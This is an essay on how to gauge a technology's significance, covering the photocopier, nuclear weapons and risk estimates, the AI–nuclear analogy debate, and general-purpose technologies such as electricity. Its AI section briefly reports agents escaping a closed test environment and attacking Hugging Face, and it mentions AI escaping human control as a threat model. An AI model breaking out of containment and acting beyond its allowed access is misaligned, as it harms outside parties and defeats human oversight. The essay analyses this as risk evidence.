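Older methods would have been adequate for much of this office copying. A typist who needed three copies of a letter could use carbon paper, and an office could run off a notice to two hundred employees on the mimeograph. Kupferberg (1971) wrote that many offices, including his own, kept urging secretaries to use carbon paper for routine jobs, and that the secretaries preferred the Xerox machine. The copier spared them a dirty and irritating task, a real but small benefit per page. Nobody would have typed most of those billions of pages, so copying them saved no typing. Any estimate of the copier's social saving, the extra cost of doing the same work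 with the next-best technology, has to allow for that.

The substitutes for the copier were much weaker in a library, because carbon paper can't copy a page that already exists. Before the copier, scholars took notes by hand. According to Alward, professors could now give students recent articles, which brought current controversies and new discoveries into teaching. Whole books became cheap to copy too. In 1967 a teacher with a Xerox machine and a small offset press could reproduce a 64-page book of poems for a class of fifty at about 0.8 cents a page, or 51 cents a copy, when the book sold for $3.75.

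The director of Princeton University Press described a friend who had cancelled all his journal subscriptions and photocopied the articles he wanted at the library. The director warned that if every scholar did this, no journals would be left. Publishers took their complaints about photocopying to court in the 1970s and lost. The Copyright Act of 1976 then wrote the doctrine of fair use into law, which permits limited copying without the owner's permission. Copyright holders later won cases against copy shops that copied protected works in bulk for profit. Scholarly journals survived, but the copier had helped to change copyright law permanently.

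The political effects are the best evidence that the copier could have deep consequences. Daniel Ellsberg used one at a friend's office, with his children's help, to reproduce the Pentagon Papers, the secret government history of the Vietnam War that newspapers published in 1971. At seven copies a minute, the 914 would take about 17 hours to copy the study's roughly 7,000 pages, while a typist producing ten pages an hour would need 700 hours. Ellsberg could perhaps have photographed the pages, so the leak might have happened anyway, but the copier made it practical for an amateur.

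The Soviet Union tightly controlled access to copiers. Samizdat, the banned writing that Soviet readers reproduced and passed on privately, circulated mostly as typescript, with a few carbon copies made at a time. Dissidents built a literature without the copier, which suggests it was not indispensable. But it might have spread their work much faster, as the authorities evidently believed.

The copier changed publishing less than some predicted. The media theorist Marshall McLuhan wrote in 1966 that xerography was "bringing a reign of terror into the world of publishing", because every reader could become an author and publisher. Fans and activists did use copiers to produce small magazines and posters, but DiDIY's *Looking back* concludes that no significant self-publishing revolution followed, and that the main result was that each office kept its own documents. This seems a little harsh,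 given the copier's effects on teaching and secrecy, but it is closer to what happened than McLuhan's forecast.

### Why the usual signs misled

The 914 spread fast partly because adopting it took little money or effort. The customer risked one month's rent, the user pressed a button, and the office could carry on much as before. Factories, by contrast, had to change their layout before electric motors brought most of their gains. Quick adoption can therefore be a sign that a technology fits into existing routines. It is not evidence that the effects will be deep, though it doesn't prove they will be shallow either, since television spread just as quickly and took up much of people's evenings.

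Sales and profits depended on Xerox's position in the market as well as on the value of copying. Xerox licensed most of its technology but kept to itself the selenium drum that let its machines print on ordinary paper, and it could charge high prices while rivals still needed treated paper. A less well-protected invention could do more good and earn much less. The copier's presence in every workplace, which staplers share, shows how widely it was used but not how much difference it made.

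The copier also led to few further inventions, with the important exception of the laser printer, which a Xerox researcher invented in the 1970s and which uses Carlson's process. Xerox's profits also paid for its Palo Alto Research Center, where engineers developed Ethernet networking and much of the design of the modern personal computer. We shouldn't credit the copier with the center's work on networking and computers, because that work depended on Xerox's money rather than its method of copying, and another rich company could have paid for it. Electricity does deserve credit for the electric light and the radio, because neither can work without it.

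The copier had no extreme outcomes either. The most alarming accident in Brooks's account is a paper jam in which a sheet touched hot parts and caught fire, and the 914 came with a small extinguisher for such fires. A copied document could embarrass a government or end a career, but could hardly do worse. So the copier ranks low among major inventions, even though forecasts of how many people would buy it were wrong by a factor of forty.

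### Krugman and the fax machine

Brooks reports that avant-garde philosophers compared xerography to the invention of the wheel. They overrated a technology that was spreading quickly. Paul Krugman made the opposite mistake when he predicted that the internet would matter no more to the economy than the fax machine. His prediction was one of six in a list that accompanied his column, *Why most economists' predictions are wrong* (Krugman, 1998).

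Krugman's reason concerned Metcalfe's law, the claim that the number of potential connections in a network grows with the square of the number of participants. Ten people can form 45 pairs, and a hundred can form 4,950. He argued that most of those pairs are worthless because most people have nothing to say to each other. The objection to the law is fair, but it doesn't show that the internet is unimportant, because a network of a billion people still contains billions of valuable connections if each user values only fifty.

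The column argued that technological progress had been disappointing, citing among other evidence that information technology employed no more than 3% or 4% of American workers. But that figure includes only the people who make the technology, not those who use it. Xerox had only 55,000 employees in 1969, when its machines were in offices all over the country. An industry's size, like its profits, can be a poor guide to its effects elsewhere.

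Krugman's other short-term forecasts also did badly. He had expected productivity growth to fall, but it did not, and only his prediction that raw material prices would rise came true (Econlib 2010). Econlib also reports that he later admitted he had been wrong to doubt the coming productivity boom.

Some of his critics relied on poor evidence too. *RE* (2000), an email Robin Hanson wrote that May, quotes the philosopher Nick Bostrom, who found the fax comparison extraordinary because the stock-market value of Cisco, a maker of network equipment, surely exceeded that of the whole fax industry. Bostrom was right to doubt the forecast, but share prices are a poor measure of a technology's effects. Xerox lost more than half its market value between June and October 1966, in a year when Americans made more copies than ever. Cisco had lost most of its value by late 2002, while the number of internet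 users kept rising.

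## Nuclear weapons: seldom used, yet momentous

Nuclear weapons are nearly the opposite of the copier. Hardly anyone has handled one, no farm or factory depends on them, and only two have been used in war. The bombs dropped on Hiroshima and Nagasaki killed an estimated 110,000 to 210,000 people, a small fraction of the roughly 70 million who died in the Second World War and far fewer than rifles have killed.

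Nuclear weapons added little to economic output but used up a good deal of it. *Atomic Audit* (1998), a Brookings Institution study edited by Stephen Schwartz, estimated that the United States spent about $5.5 trillion on nuclear weapons from 1940 to 1996, in 1996 prices. That was roughly 11% of all federal spending. More than half went on the missiles, aircraft and submarines to deliver them.

Nuclear weapons also changed how states treated one another. A *Foreign Affairs* essay of September 2026, which the Azerbaijani news site Minval published in Russian, gives several examples. South Korea and Taiwan abandoned early weapons programmes after the United States offered them protection and access to its markets, and threatened to withdraw military support if they refused. Israeli air strikes destroyed programmes in Iraq and Syria. In 1963 President Kennedy predicted that 15 to 25 states would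 have the bomb within a decade, but only nine have it today. Counting explosions does not measure these effects. Even so, the main reason for ranking nuclear weapons so high is the possibility of a future nuclear war.

### The expected toll of a nuclear war

One way to account for a possible nuclear war is to calculate expected impact, which weights each possible outcome by its probability. The example here measures impact in deaths and starts with one outcome, a full-scale war between the United States and Russia.

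Martin Hellman, an engineer at Stanford University, estimated the yearly chance of such a war in *Risk Analysis of Nuclear Deterrence* (2008). He considered only wars that grow out of a confrontation like the Cuban missile crisis of 1962, and multiplied four numbers:

1. In fifty years he counted three events that could have set off a crisis of this kind, or 0.06 a year.
2. One of the three did set one off, so he used a probability of 1/3.
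3. He put the chance that such a crisis leads to the use of a nuclear weapon at 10% to 50%.
4. He put the chance that this first use grows into full-scale war at 10% to 50% as well.

The low values give 0.06 × 1/3 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.0002, or 0.02% a year. The high values give 0.06 × 1/3 × 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.005, or 0.5% a year. The first two numbers are based on a handful of events, and the last two are judgements. The 1962 crisis is a reason not to set the third near zero. According to the essay in Minval, American officers planned an invasion of Cuba without knowing how many Soviet nuclear weapons were there, a Soviet submarine nearly fired a nuclear torpedo at American ships, and nuclear-armed fighters went to escort an American spy plane that had strayed into Soviet airspace.

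For *Can Humanity Achieve a Century of Nuclear Peace?* (2024), the Forecasting Research Institute instead asked experts and superforecasters (people with unusually good records in forecasting tournaments) for the chance that nuclear weapons would kill more than ten million people by 2045. The median answer was 5% among experts and 1% among superforecasters. Spread evenly over 21 years, these come to about 0.24% and 0.05% a year, both within Hellman's range.

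*Global food insecurity and famine* (Xia, Robock and colleagues, 2022) models a war between the United States and Russia. It estimates 360 million deaths from the explosions and fires, and more than 5 billion once smoke from burning cities has dimmed the sun and ruined harvests for two years. The table multiplies each yearly chance by each death toll.

| Yearly chance of war | Expected deaths a year, without famine (360 million) | Expected deaths a year, with famine (5 billion) |
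|---|---|---|
| 0.02% (Hellman, low) | 72,000 | 1 million |
| 0.05% (superforecasters) | 180,000 | 2.5 million |
| 0.24% (experts) | 860,000 | 12 million |
| 0.5% (Hellman, high) | 1.8 million | 25 million |

The highest figure is about 350 times the lowest, because Hellman's high estimate of the chance is 25 times his low one and including the famine multiplies the result by about 14. Researchers disagree about the famine. Reisner and colleagues (2018), at the Los Alamos laboratory, simulated a smaller war between India and Pakistan and found that much less soot would reach the upper atmosphere than earlier studies had assumed.

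The two middle rows probably overstate the toll, because the forecasters estimated the chance of any nuclear catastrophe with more than ten million deaths, and such a catastrophe could be much smaller than an all-out war. If every such catastrophe killed exactly ten million people, the experts' estimate of 0.24% would mean 24,000 expected deaths a year.

These numbers are still large compared with the deaths from the 1945 bombings, which average between 1,400 and 2,600 a year over the 81 years since. Road accidents kill about 1.2 million people a year, so the experts' estimate without famine puts nuclear war somewhat below traffic as a cause of death. Unlike traffic, which kills at much the same rate every year, nuclear war kills nobody in almost every year.

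The absence of nuclear war since 1945 rules out a very high yearly risk, but it doesn't prove that the risk is tiny. If the yearly chance had been 5%, the probability of getting through 81 years without a nuclear war would have been 0.95⁸¹, or under 2%. At 0.5% a year it would have been 67%, and at 0.02% it would have been 98%. Because 81 years without a nuclear war would be likely at either end of Hellman's range, the record gives little help in choosing between them.

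### Did the bomb keep the peace?

Nuclear weapons may also have prevented wars. *Nuclear Deterrence in the Age of AGI* (Goldstein and Salib, 2025) gives the standard view that nuclear deterrence was central to keeping the United States and the Soviet Union from fighting an all-out war. Deterrence depends on second-strike capability, which Sam Winter-Levy describes in an interview with 80,000 Hours as a state's capacity to answer a nuclear attack with a devastating one of its own.

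If the standard view is right, the lives saved by deterrence add to the significance of nuclear weapons, just as deaths do. Suppose, with invented numbers, that without nuclear weapons there would have been a 0.5% chance each year of another conventional world war killing 70 million people, and that deterrence removed that risk. Deterrence would then have saved an expected 350,000 lives a year.

In *The Essential Irrelevance of Nuclear Weapons* (1988), the political scientist John Mueller argued that there was little risk of major war for nuclear weapons to prevent, because the peace was already well supported without them. Everyone in power after 1945 remembered the Second World War and had no wish to repeat it. The United States and the Soviet Union had come out of that war fairly satisfied with their positions. Soviet doctrine favoured revolution and subversion abroad over a direct attack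 on the West, and Soviet leaders knew that American industry could outproduce them in a long war. Leaders on both sides also feared that a small clash would grow into a large one.

Mueller compared a nuclear war to a jump from a fiftieth-floor window and a conventional world war to a jump from the fifth floor. The higher jump is more frightening to think about, but anyone reasonably content with life will avoid both. He granted that nuclear weapons had affected military budgets, planning and political rhetoric.

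Robert Jervis argued in *The Political Effects of Nuclear Weapons* (1988) that nuclear war differs from conventional war because the losing side can still destroy the winner. A government that starts a conventional war can hope to protect its own people by winning. Leaders may gamble on a war if they expect a quick victory with few losses, but they have much less reason to if they know their cities would be destroyed even if they won.

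The 1930s look like good evidence for Jervis, since the memory of the First World War did not prevent the Second. Mueller answers in *Retreat from Doomsday* (1989) that the First World War had turned nearly everyone in Europe against another great war, and that Hitler was the exception. This may well be true, but if one leader could start a great war despite that memory, a peace that depends on memory is fragile, and it becomes more fragile as the people who remember die.

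The Cuban crisis doesn't clearly support either side. Fear of nuclear war surely made Kennedy and Khrushchev more cautious once it had begun, as Jervis would expect. But the quarrel was about nuclear missiles, so the crisis wouldn't have happened without nuclear weapons. Plenty of conflict also continued under deterrence, which Winter-Levy says ended neither coercion nor the risk of outright war.

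We have only one Cold War to study, so nobody can say with much confidence how it would have gone without the bomb. Jervis seems more convincing about what leaders do in a crisis, and Mueller about how few of them wanted a world war. If Mueller is right, nuclear weapons did not keep the peace, and the figures in the table should probably be lower too, because leaders this reluctant to fight are less likely to start a nuclear war. The figures would still be above zero, since a war can also begin with a false alarm or a captain who misreads his situation. Mueller's argument is much stronger against the claim that the bomb kept the peace than against the claim that it could still kill hundreds of millions of people.

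### What researchers take from nuclear history

Prominent people have compared AI to nuclear weapons. According to Minval, Elon Musk has called AI far more dangerous than nuclear weapons. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, recommends a history of the atomic bomb to his staff and has compared himself to Leo Szilard, the physicist who conceived the nuclear chain reaction in 1933.

To see how researchers use the comparison, Hatz reviewed 43 works that draw lessons for AI from nuclear history. She searched academic databases, a preprint archive and the web for English-language articles and reports, screened their titles, abstracts and introductions, and checked their reference lists for more. She included works that were mainly about the risks or governance of AI and drew explicitly on the nuclear domain, which she defined broadly enough to include the Cold War. She excluded works that discuss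 the analogy without looking closely at a nuclear case or theory, and works that make no recommendations.

Her method selects for researchers who believed they could learn something from nuclear weapons. The review is therefore a good guide to how these researchers use the analogy, but it doesn't show what share of experts think the analogy is good, or whether the lessons are correct.

These works and their critics list considerable differences between nuclear weapons and AI. Nuclear weapons are a narrow class of military technology, while AI has uses across the whole economy. Governments built the bomb and still control it, but private companies lead in AI. Inspectors can trace uranium and plutonium, whereas AI is software that people can copy and is hard to detect. AI also changes faster, and there is far less agreement about its dangers than there was about those of nuclear weapons after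 Hiroshima.

Hatz's main finding is that researchers use the analogy in three ways that don't require AI and nuclear weapons to be closely alike. One is as a source of concepts. For instance, Stafford and colleagues (2022) built a model that combines features of a nuclear arms race and a patent race. In their model, spending on safety can increase the danger because it encourages competitors to deploy immature systems sooner. The danger is also especially high when rivals are closely matched.

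Toby Ord (2022) looked at how Soviet spies penetrated the Manhattan Project's security, and concluded that rival AI teams would stay close behind a leader even if the leader guarded its work just as tightly. He therefore rejects plans that leave safety research until just before a powerful system is ready, since the leader would have very little time for it.

Lastly, precedents can make bold proposals respectable. In the late 1940s, governments seriously discussed giving an international body a monopoly over all dangerous nuclear activities. The plan failed, but anyone proposing an equally drastic arrangement for AI can point out that governments once considered one.

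Nuclear history is useful in all three cases, but they justify different amounts of confidence. Ord has evidence from an actual project, and AI companies also have secrets that rivals want. Stafford and colleagues derive their result from their model's assumptions, so nuclear history suggested what to study but didn't show that AI developers behave this way. The failed plan of the 1940s shows only that people once considered such an idea. None of the three shows that AI is as dangerous as the bomb.

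### The dispute of 2025 and 2026

*Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) makes the fullest recent case for comparing AI with nuclear weapons. Dan Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, Eric Schmidt used to run Google, and Alexandr Wang founded the data company Scale AI. They accept that electricity captures AI's general usefulness and the printing press its cultural effects, but object that neither comparison conveys the danger to national security. They instead group AI with nuclear, chemical and biological technology, because all of these add to a country's power and could cause mass destruction. Chakravorti (2026) also prefers the nuclear comparison to electrification, citing the risk to whole systems and the need for coordination.

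Hendrycks and his co-authors describe three ways AI could lead to disaster. A state could use AI to gain such a military advantage that its rivals' nuclear weapons no longer protected them, for example by locating every missile submarine. Terrorists could use AI to design a biological weapon. Or an AI system could escape human control.

They also predict a form of deterrence, which they call Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, after the Cold War's Mutual Assured Destruction. Any state that tried to dominate the others through AI could expect them to sabotage the project by hacking it or even bombing its data centres. Cold War deterrence, however, relied on the threat of retaliation after an attack, and everyone could tell whether an attack had happened. States sabotaging a rival's AI project would have to act before it was finished, based on what their spies believed about its progress. Israel's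 strikes on reactors in Iraq and Syria look like a closer precedent than the standoff between Washington and Moscow.

In 1953 the physicist Robert Oppenheimer likened the superpowers to two scorpions in a bottle, each able to kill the other only at the risk of its own life. Andreas Kluth, in *The AI panic needs some nuclear metaphors*, considers this comparison too optimistic for AI. He links the scorpions to the Prisoner's Dilemma, a game in which each player does better by betraying the other, whatever the other does, although both would be better off if they cooperated. Players who meet repeatedly can settle into cooperation, as he thinks the superpowers did.

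Kluth sees the AI race as closer to Chicken, in which two drivers speed towards each other, each hoping the other will swerve. A player who is certain that the other won't swerve does best to swerve. The danger comes from uncertainty and accident. We can't learn from nuclear history which game fits the AI race, because that depends on what the competitors want, particularly whether a company or government would slow down if it were sure that its rival would not.

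Many critics object to using the comparison to guide policy. Klyman and Piliero's *AI and the A-bomb* (2024) raised some of the differences on Hatz's list, and AI Frontiers' *Nuclear Non-Proliferation Is the Wrong Framework for AI Governance* argues that AI, as a general-purpose technology, is too unlike the bomb for policy to rest on the analogy.

The *Foreign Affairs* essay grants that AI resembles nuclear weapons in being powerful and hard to control, but it rejects nuclear governance as a template for two reasons. First, the technologies differ. Digi24's Romanian account of the essay, *„Norocul se poate epuiza”. Bomba atomică nu este un model pentru guvernarea*, stresses one difference, which is that people can copy, transfer and adapt AI models. Second, nuclear governance did less well than its admirers think. India, Israel, Pakistan and North Korea all built the bomb, and the world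 avoided war in 1962 partly by luck.

Gibbons (2026), in *The Manhattan Project Mindset*, tests the analogy one feature at a time. An American president can order a nuclear strike alone, and the head of an AI company can make an enormous decision about releasing a model. She thinks the comparison is useful because it highlights how much depends on one person. But it fails to account for differences in restraints. Voters choose the president, Congress can impeach the president, and officers can refuse an illegal order, while a chief executive answers mainly to investors.

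The armed forces also work hard to keep nuclear weapons in the right hands and prevent accidental launches, whereas AI companies make money by distributing their models as widely as they can. Gibbons argues that AI is harder to control than nuclear weapons, citing the attack on Hugging Face, which OpenAI's agents carried out after escaping a closed test environment.

### High stakes and similar workings

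Much of this dispute treats two independent claims as one. The first is that the stakes of AI are as high as those of nuclear weapons. The second is that AI works like nuclear weapons, or that governments could control it in the same way.

In 2023, hundreds of AI researchers and executives signed a public statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war. A pandemic could kill as many people as a nuclear war, but countries can't deter a virus by threatening retaliation, as they try to deter a nuclear attack.

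Judging the stakes requires evidence about the size and probability of disasters. For nuclear war, the immediate size is fairly well known from two destroyed cities and about two thousand test explosions, but the probability is harder to estimate. For AI, both are uncertain, though one can still calculate how likely a disaster would have to be for the stakes to match those of nuclear war. If the worst case is the death of all 8.2 billion people, a yearly chance of about one in 9,500 gives the same expected deaths as the experts' estimate for nuclear war without famine (860,000 a year). Matching the highest figure in the table, 25 million a year, would require a yearly chance of about one in 330.

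One in 9,500 is a small probability, so a forecaster who gives any serious credence to extinction from AI within decades should accept that the stakes are comparable. But even a small probability needs evidence to support it. Narayanan and Kapoor, who regard the usual idea of superintelligence as incoherent, would reject this route to extinction altogether. Useful evidence would include tests of whether AI helps untrained people make biological weapons, signs that systems can evade control for long periods, and measurements of how quickly defences improve. The attack on Hugging Face is relevant because it shows that agents can break out of a test and do harm outside it, but it provides almost no evidence about whether the harm could reach millions of deaths.

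*Today's AI Threat*, from CISAC, a security research centre at Stanford, objects to equating AI with the immediate effects of a nuclear attack and finds nuclear winter a closer match. Xia, Robock and colleagues estimate that more than nine-tenths of the deaths from a nuclear war would come from the famine that followed. The damage from AI could therefore be large even if it came slowly.

Evidence about how the technologies work is more practical. Some of it is already available, and we can assess it without knowing whether AI could ever kill anyone. Inspectors can find the essential materials to some extent. Hendrycks and his co-authors liken AI chips to uranium, and few factories make the best chips, but Hatz notes that chips are harder to detect because they are not radioactive. A thief who steals a warhead has only one warhead, and its owners can find that it is missing, but someone who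 copies a trained model leaves the original in place and can make more copies without the chips that trained it.

The objections from Gibbons and the *Foreign Affairs* essay are mostly about how the two technologies work. They are persuasive, but they are reasons to worry more about AI, not less. If AI models can do great harm, the ease of copying them, the number of companies building them and the pressure to sell them all make a disaster more likely than it would be with warheads in guarded bunkers. Gibbons herself argues that if the models are as dangerous as some experts claim, they need the same protection as nuclear weapons, and she doubts that this is possible.

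## General-purpose technologies and their slow effects

Critics of the nuclear comparison often object that AI is a general-purpose technology and the bomb is not. Calling AI general-purpose puts it in the same class as electricity, an idea that has spread well beyond economics. The AI researcher Andrew Ng popularised the slogan "AI is the new electricity" in a 2017 speech. Ding and Dafoe (2021) report in *Engines of Power* that a Google search for the exact phrase returned about 37,000 results in January 2020. But a technology can be famous and widely used without meeting the criteria for a general-purpose technology.

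### The three tests

The economists Timothy Bresnahan and Manuel Trajtenberg set out the tests in a paper that they circulated in 1992 and published in 1995.

1. Pervasiveness: a wide range of industries use the technology in their own work.
2. Continuing improvement: the technology keeps getting better or cheaper over a long period.
3. Further inventions: the industries that use the technology get more out of their own research because of it, and so invent things that they otherwise would not have.

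These tests are connected. When the technology improves, its users gain more from inventing things that build on it, so they invent more and buy more of the technology. The bigger market then makes further improvement more profitable for the supplier.

The same feedback can hold a technology back. In an invented example, a maker of electric motors would have to spend 10 to develop a better motor, and would earn 4 from each industry that redesigned its machines around it. The redesign costs an industry 5, and is worth 8 with the better motor but only 3 with the old one. If four industries redesign, the motor maker earns 16 after spending 10, and each industry comes out 3 ahead. If the motor maker develops the new motor and no industry redesigns, it loses 10, and an industry that redesigns around the old motor loses 2. The better motor may therefore never be developed, even though the motor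 maker and the industries would all gain if they acted together.

The motor maker needs customers in at least three industries to make a profit, so one large, dependable customer can determine whether it does. Armed forces have sometimes helped a technology through this stage. Ding and Dafoe cite research on the US Army Signal Corps, which played an important part in developing the transistor.

### Two dozen in ten thousand years

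Richard Lipsey, Kenneth Carlaw and Clifford Bekar drew up the best-known list of general-purpose technologies for their 2005 book *Economic Transformations*. It has 24 entries, from the beginning of farming onward. The table shows the main ones.

| Period | Technologies |
|---|---|
| Prehistory and the ancient world | Domestication of plants, domestication of animals, smelting of ore, the wheel, writing, bronze, iron |
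| Middle Ages to 1700 | Waterwheel, three-masted sailing ship, printing |
| 1700 to 1900 | Steam engine, factory system, railway, steamship, internal combustion engine, electricity |
| Since 1900 | Motor vehicle, aeroplane, mass production, computer, lean production, internet, biotechnology |

In a later review, *General Purpose Technologies in Theory, Application and Controversy*, Bekar, Carlaw and Lipsey define general-purpose technologies as technologies, or closely related groups of them, that most of the economy uses, that keep improving in efficiency and range, and that enable "a cascade of further inventions and innovations". They include technologies with only one use, such as ships and railways, if most of the economy depends on them. Unlike Bresnahan and Trajtenberg, they also require that a general-purpose technology have no close substitutes. Without electricity, for instance,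 there would be no computers, lasers or electron microscopes.

Other scholars think the list is too long. Discussing an earlier version in *General Purpose Technologies and Surges in Productivity*, David and Wright (1999) worried that the concept was being applied to too many technologies and suggested that history might be too short for so many separate revolutions. Mokyr (2006), in a review of *Economic Transformations*, asks why ships qualify and the screw does not, when almost every machine contains screws. He also distinguishes electric power, which is used to make many other goods, from a printing press, which can print anything but produces only print.

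Some economists recognise only two or three general-purpose technologies since the industrial revolution, namely steam, electricity and, more controversially, computing. Joining that list would make AI the third or fourth such technology in 250 years. Membership would mean less on a longer list that includes lean production, which few people outside manufacturing could describe.

### The copier and the bomb

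The office copier does better on these tests than its modest effects would suggest. Nearly every organisation had one, and the machines improved for decades, gaining speed, colour and the ability to sort and staple. But the copier did little to help other industries invent things. It helped an insurance company pass its papers around, but didn't help it invent new kinds of insurance. Even the laser printer came from the copier industry.

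Although both only reproduce pages, the printing press has a stronger claim than the copier to be a general-purpose technology because people had fewer alternatives to it. Before the press, anyone who wanted a second copy of a book had to write it out or pay someone to, and newspapers and cheap textbooks weren't feasible. The copier had several substitutes in ordinary office work, so it also fails Bekar and colleagues' extra requirement.

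Nuclear weapons fail the pervasiveness test because industries such as health care and farming can't build new products around a warhead. Ding and Dafoe use them as an example of a narrow technology, in contrast to electricity. The weapons did improve very fast. The Hiroshima bomb had the force of about 15,000 tons of TNT, and by 1961 the Soviet Union had tested one of about 50 million tons, more than 3,000 times as powerful. Nuclear technology as a whole comes a little closer to passing the test, because it includes power stations and medical isotopes, although coal, gas and rivers can generate the same electricity.

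The tests for a general-purpose technology do not measure significance. Nuclear weapons fail them and could still kill hundreds of millions of people. Lasers pass, according to Bekar and colleagues, because astronomers, shops and hospitals all use them for things that would otherwise be impossible. Yet lasers fitted easily into the existing economy and caused none of the upheaval that came with steam or electricity. If AI is a general-purpose technology, we should expect it to be used widely and to lead to inventions in other fields, but we would still know almost nothing about its most extreme possible effects.

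### Electric motors and the American factory

Electricity is the standard example of a general-purpose technology whose benefits came late. Thomas Edison demonstrated his light bulb in 1879. Twenty years later, electric light had reached only 3% of American homes, and 8% of homes in towns, according to the economic historian Paul David (1990). Electric motors supplied less than 5% of the mechanical power in factories at the turn of the century, according to *The Dynamo, the Computer, and ChatGPT*. Their share rose to just over 50% in 1919 and nearly 80% in 1929.

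Productivity rose later still. For about three decades before the end of the First World War, American manufacturing output per unit of capital and labour grew by less than 1% a year. David and Wright report that the rate was more than 5% a year between 1919 and 1929.

The layout of factories caused much of the delay. A steam engine turned a long overhead shaft, and belts ran from the shaft to each machine. The machines that needed the most power had to stand near the shaft, regardless of the order of the work. When owners first bought electric motors, they mostly used them to turn shorter shafts, each driving a group of machines. This "group drive" saved some energy but left the building and the order of work much as before. Many owners did not adopt even group drive, because their existing plant still worked and replacing it would have lost them money.

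The larger gains came from "unit drive", in which every machine had its own motor. Managers could arrange the machines in the order of the work, on a single floor. The walls no longer had to hold up heavy shafting, so buildings were lighter and cheaper. A repair in one department no longer stopped the whole plant. Materials moved through the plant faster, so the same equipment produced more. Firms could make these changes most easily in a new building, and the favorable investment climate of the 1920s allowed them to build many.

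David and Wright checked whether a few star industries accounted for the productivity surge of the 1920s. They found that productivity growth sped up in 13 of the 14 main branches of manufacturing, and that industries which electrified more also tended to get more output from their capital. They liken this growth to yeast, which makes the whole loaf rise, rather than mushrooms, which pop up here and there, a contrast they borrow from the economist Arnold Harberger. Both findings are what one would expect from a general-purpose technology, and they are much better evidence than the fact that electricity use and productivity rose in the same decade.

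David and Wright attribute the surge to the combination of electrification and rising labour costs. Power from the big utilities became much cheaper after 1914, partly because state regulation replaced control by individual towns and let companies build regional networks. Meanwhile, labour became more expensive. More than a million Europeans a year had emigrated to the United States in the decade before the First World War, but the war and then the immigration laws of the early 1920s reduced the flow. Relative to prices in general, industrial wages after 1920 were 50% to 70% higher than ten years earlier. Employers therefore had a strong reason to use workers more efficiently just when electric motors made it easier.

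The forty-year delay before electricity raised productivity partly reflects American labour markets and utility law. If immigration had continued, for example, the same motors might have raised productivity more slowly, or later. Those conditions have little to do with how long a hospital will need to make good use of AI, and this weakens any forecast that simply copies electricity's timetable.

### Solow's remark and the J-curve

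In 1987 the economist Robert Solow remarked that "you can see the computer age everywhere but in the productivity statistics". David replied in his 1990 paper that an observer in 1900 could have said the same of dynamos, the machines that generate electric current, and would have been wrong to conclude that electricity didn't matter. American productivity growth rose in the second half of the 1990s, which seemed to support his comparison, but the boom faded within about ten years.

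Steam was slow to raise productivity. Kishtainy cites the economic historian Nicholas Crafts, who found that its gains came only after 1830, some sixty years after James Watt patented his improved engine. One reason is that a technology used in a small part of the economy adds little to overall growth. If the industries that use steam make up 5% of the economy and their productivity rises by 4% a year, productivity in the economy as a whole rises by only 0.2% a year. Kishtainy says the gains from computing were unusually quick and large by comparison, which he takes as a sign that societies have become better at using new technology.

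In *General Purpose Technologies*, Jovanovic and Rousseau (2005) compared how the American economy responded to electricity and to information technology. They found that electricity spread more broadly and that the productivity slowdown was worse in the computer era.

Economists have two main explanations for why growth can slow after a powerful invention arrives. One is Helpman and Trajtenberg's model in *A Time to Sow and a Time to Reap*, in which a new general-purpose technology is of little use until firms have developed enough equipment and methods to go with it. Until then, output grows slowly or even falls.

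Erik Brynjolfsson, Daniel Rock and Chad Syverson also point to a measurement problem, which they call the productivity J-curve. Much of what firms invest in a new technology is intangible, such as retraining staff, developing new procedures and reorganising records. Statisticians count the wages of the people who do this work but mostly miss the value of what they create.

Suppose a firm has 100 workers who produce 100 units a year. It takes 10 of them off production for a year to rebuild its procedures around AI, so it produces 90 units. Measured output per worker falls by 10%, because the statistics don't count the new procedures as output, although they are valuable. The next year all 100 are back in production, and the new procedures help them produce 115 units. Measured productivity rises by 28%, from 90 to 115, but the true improvement over the old procedures is 15%, and part of that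 is the return on the previous year's investment. The statistics understate the gain at first and overstate it later, so a graph of measured productivity dips and then climbs, like a J.

Brynjolfsson, Rock and Syverson estimated in 2021 that American productivity at the end of 2017 was 15.9% higher than the official figures showed, after adjusting for intangible investment related to computers and software. They inferred the size of this investment from companies' stock-market values. This is reasonable because investors pay for assets that accountants leave out, but investors also sometimes overvalue companies, as they did Cisco before its shares fell in 2000.

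Enthusiasts can also use the J-curve to explain away disappointing results. During the initial dip in measured productivity, a firm that is building something valuable looks the same as one that is wasting its money on AI. Weak productivity figures are therefore poor evidence that AI has failed, and no evidence that it is about to succeed.

A general-purpose technology can also spread without causing a slump. Bekar and colleagues point out that economists designed the early models to predict slowdowns and surges, and that later models, which start from the features of the technologies themselves, allow for growth without either. They give the example of lasers, which spread without forcing anyone to reorganise. Whether a technology causes these swings depends largely on how much firms have to change before it becomes useful to them.

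### Electricity goes to war

A general-purpose technology can slowly change more than economic growth. Ding and Dafoe studied how electricity affected military power, a subject that scholars had largely ignored. One systematic review of 60 military innovations, which drew on 73 books and articles, doesn't mention electricity.

Electricity's military effects were large but scattered. Wireless telegraphy let admirals coordinate a fleet. Searchlights protected forts against night attacks. Submarines ran on diesel engines and electric motors, and gunners aimed with electrical fire control. None of these altered the balance of power as the atomic bomb did, and they took decades to spread through the armed forces. Electricity also made factories more productive, so a country could make more weapons of every kind, including those with no electrical parts.

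Ding and Dafoe argue from this that a general-purpose technology favours armed forces that can draw on a strong civilian industry. In 1904 Russia was the first country to use electronic countermeasures in combat, but it had too few electrical engineers, firms and power stations to develop them further. Russian electricity output per person did not reach Britain's 1910 level until 1930. To separate the effect of this weak electrical industry from Russia's other difficulties, Ding and Dafoe also examine how well Russia kept pace with Britain in submarines, a narrower technology.

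Two countries are weak evidence for a general law, and Russia went through two revolutions and a civil war in these years. Still, the argument offers a useful alternative to thinking of AI as a new kind of bomb. Most discussion of military AI is about particular weapons, such as autonomous drones. If AI resembles electricity, its largest effect on military power could come through better logistics, maintenance and industrial output, and a country could not catch up by copying one system. The history of electricity is also some evidence against predictions that AI will help rising powers leapfrog the United States, although AI software is easier to copy than a power station was.

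### Is the concept any use?

The economic historian Alexander Field doubts that the generality of a technology is a good guide to its significance. The cotton gin, which separates cotton fibres from seeds, had only one purpose but enormous consequences, while the felt-tipped pen has many uses but barely improved on earlier pens. He also questions whether steam, electricity and computing have enough in common for lessons from one to apply to the others.

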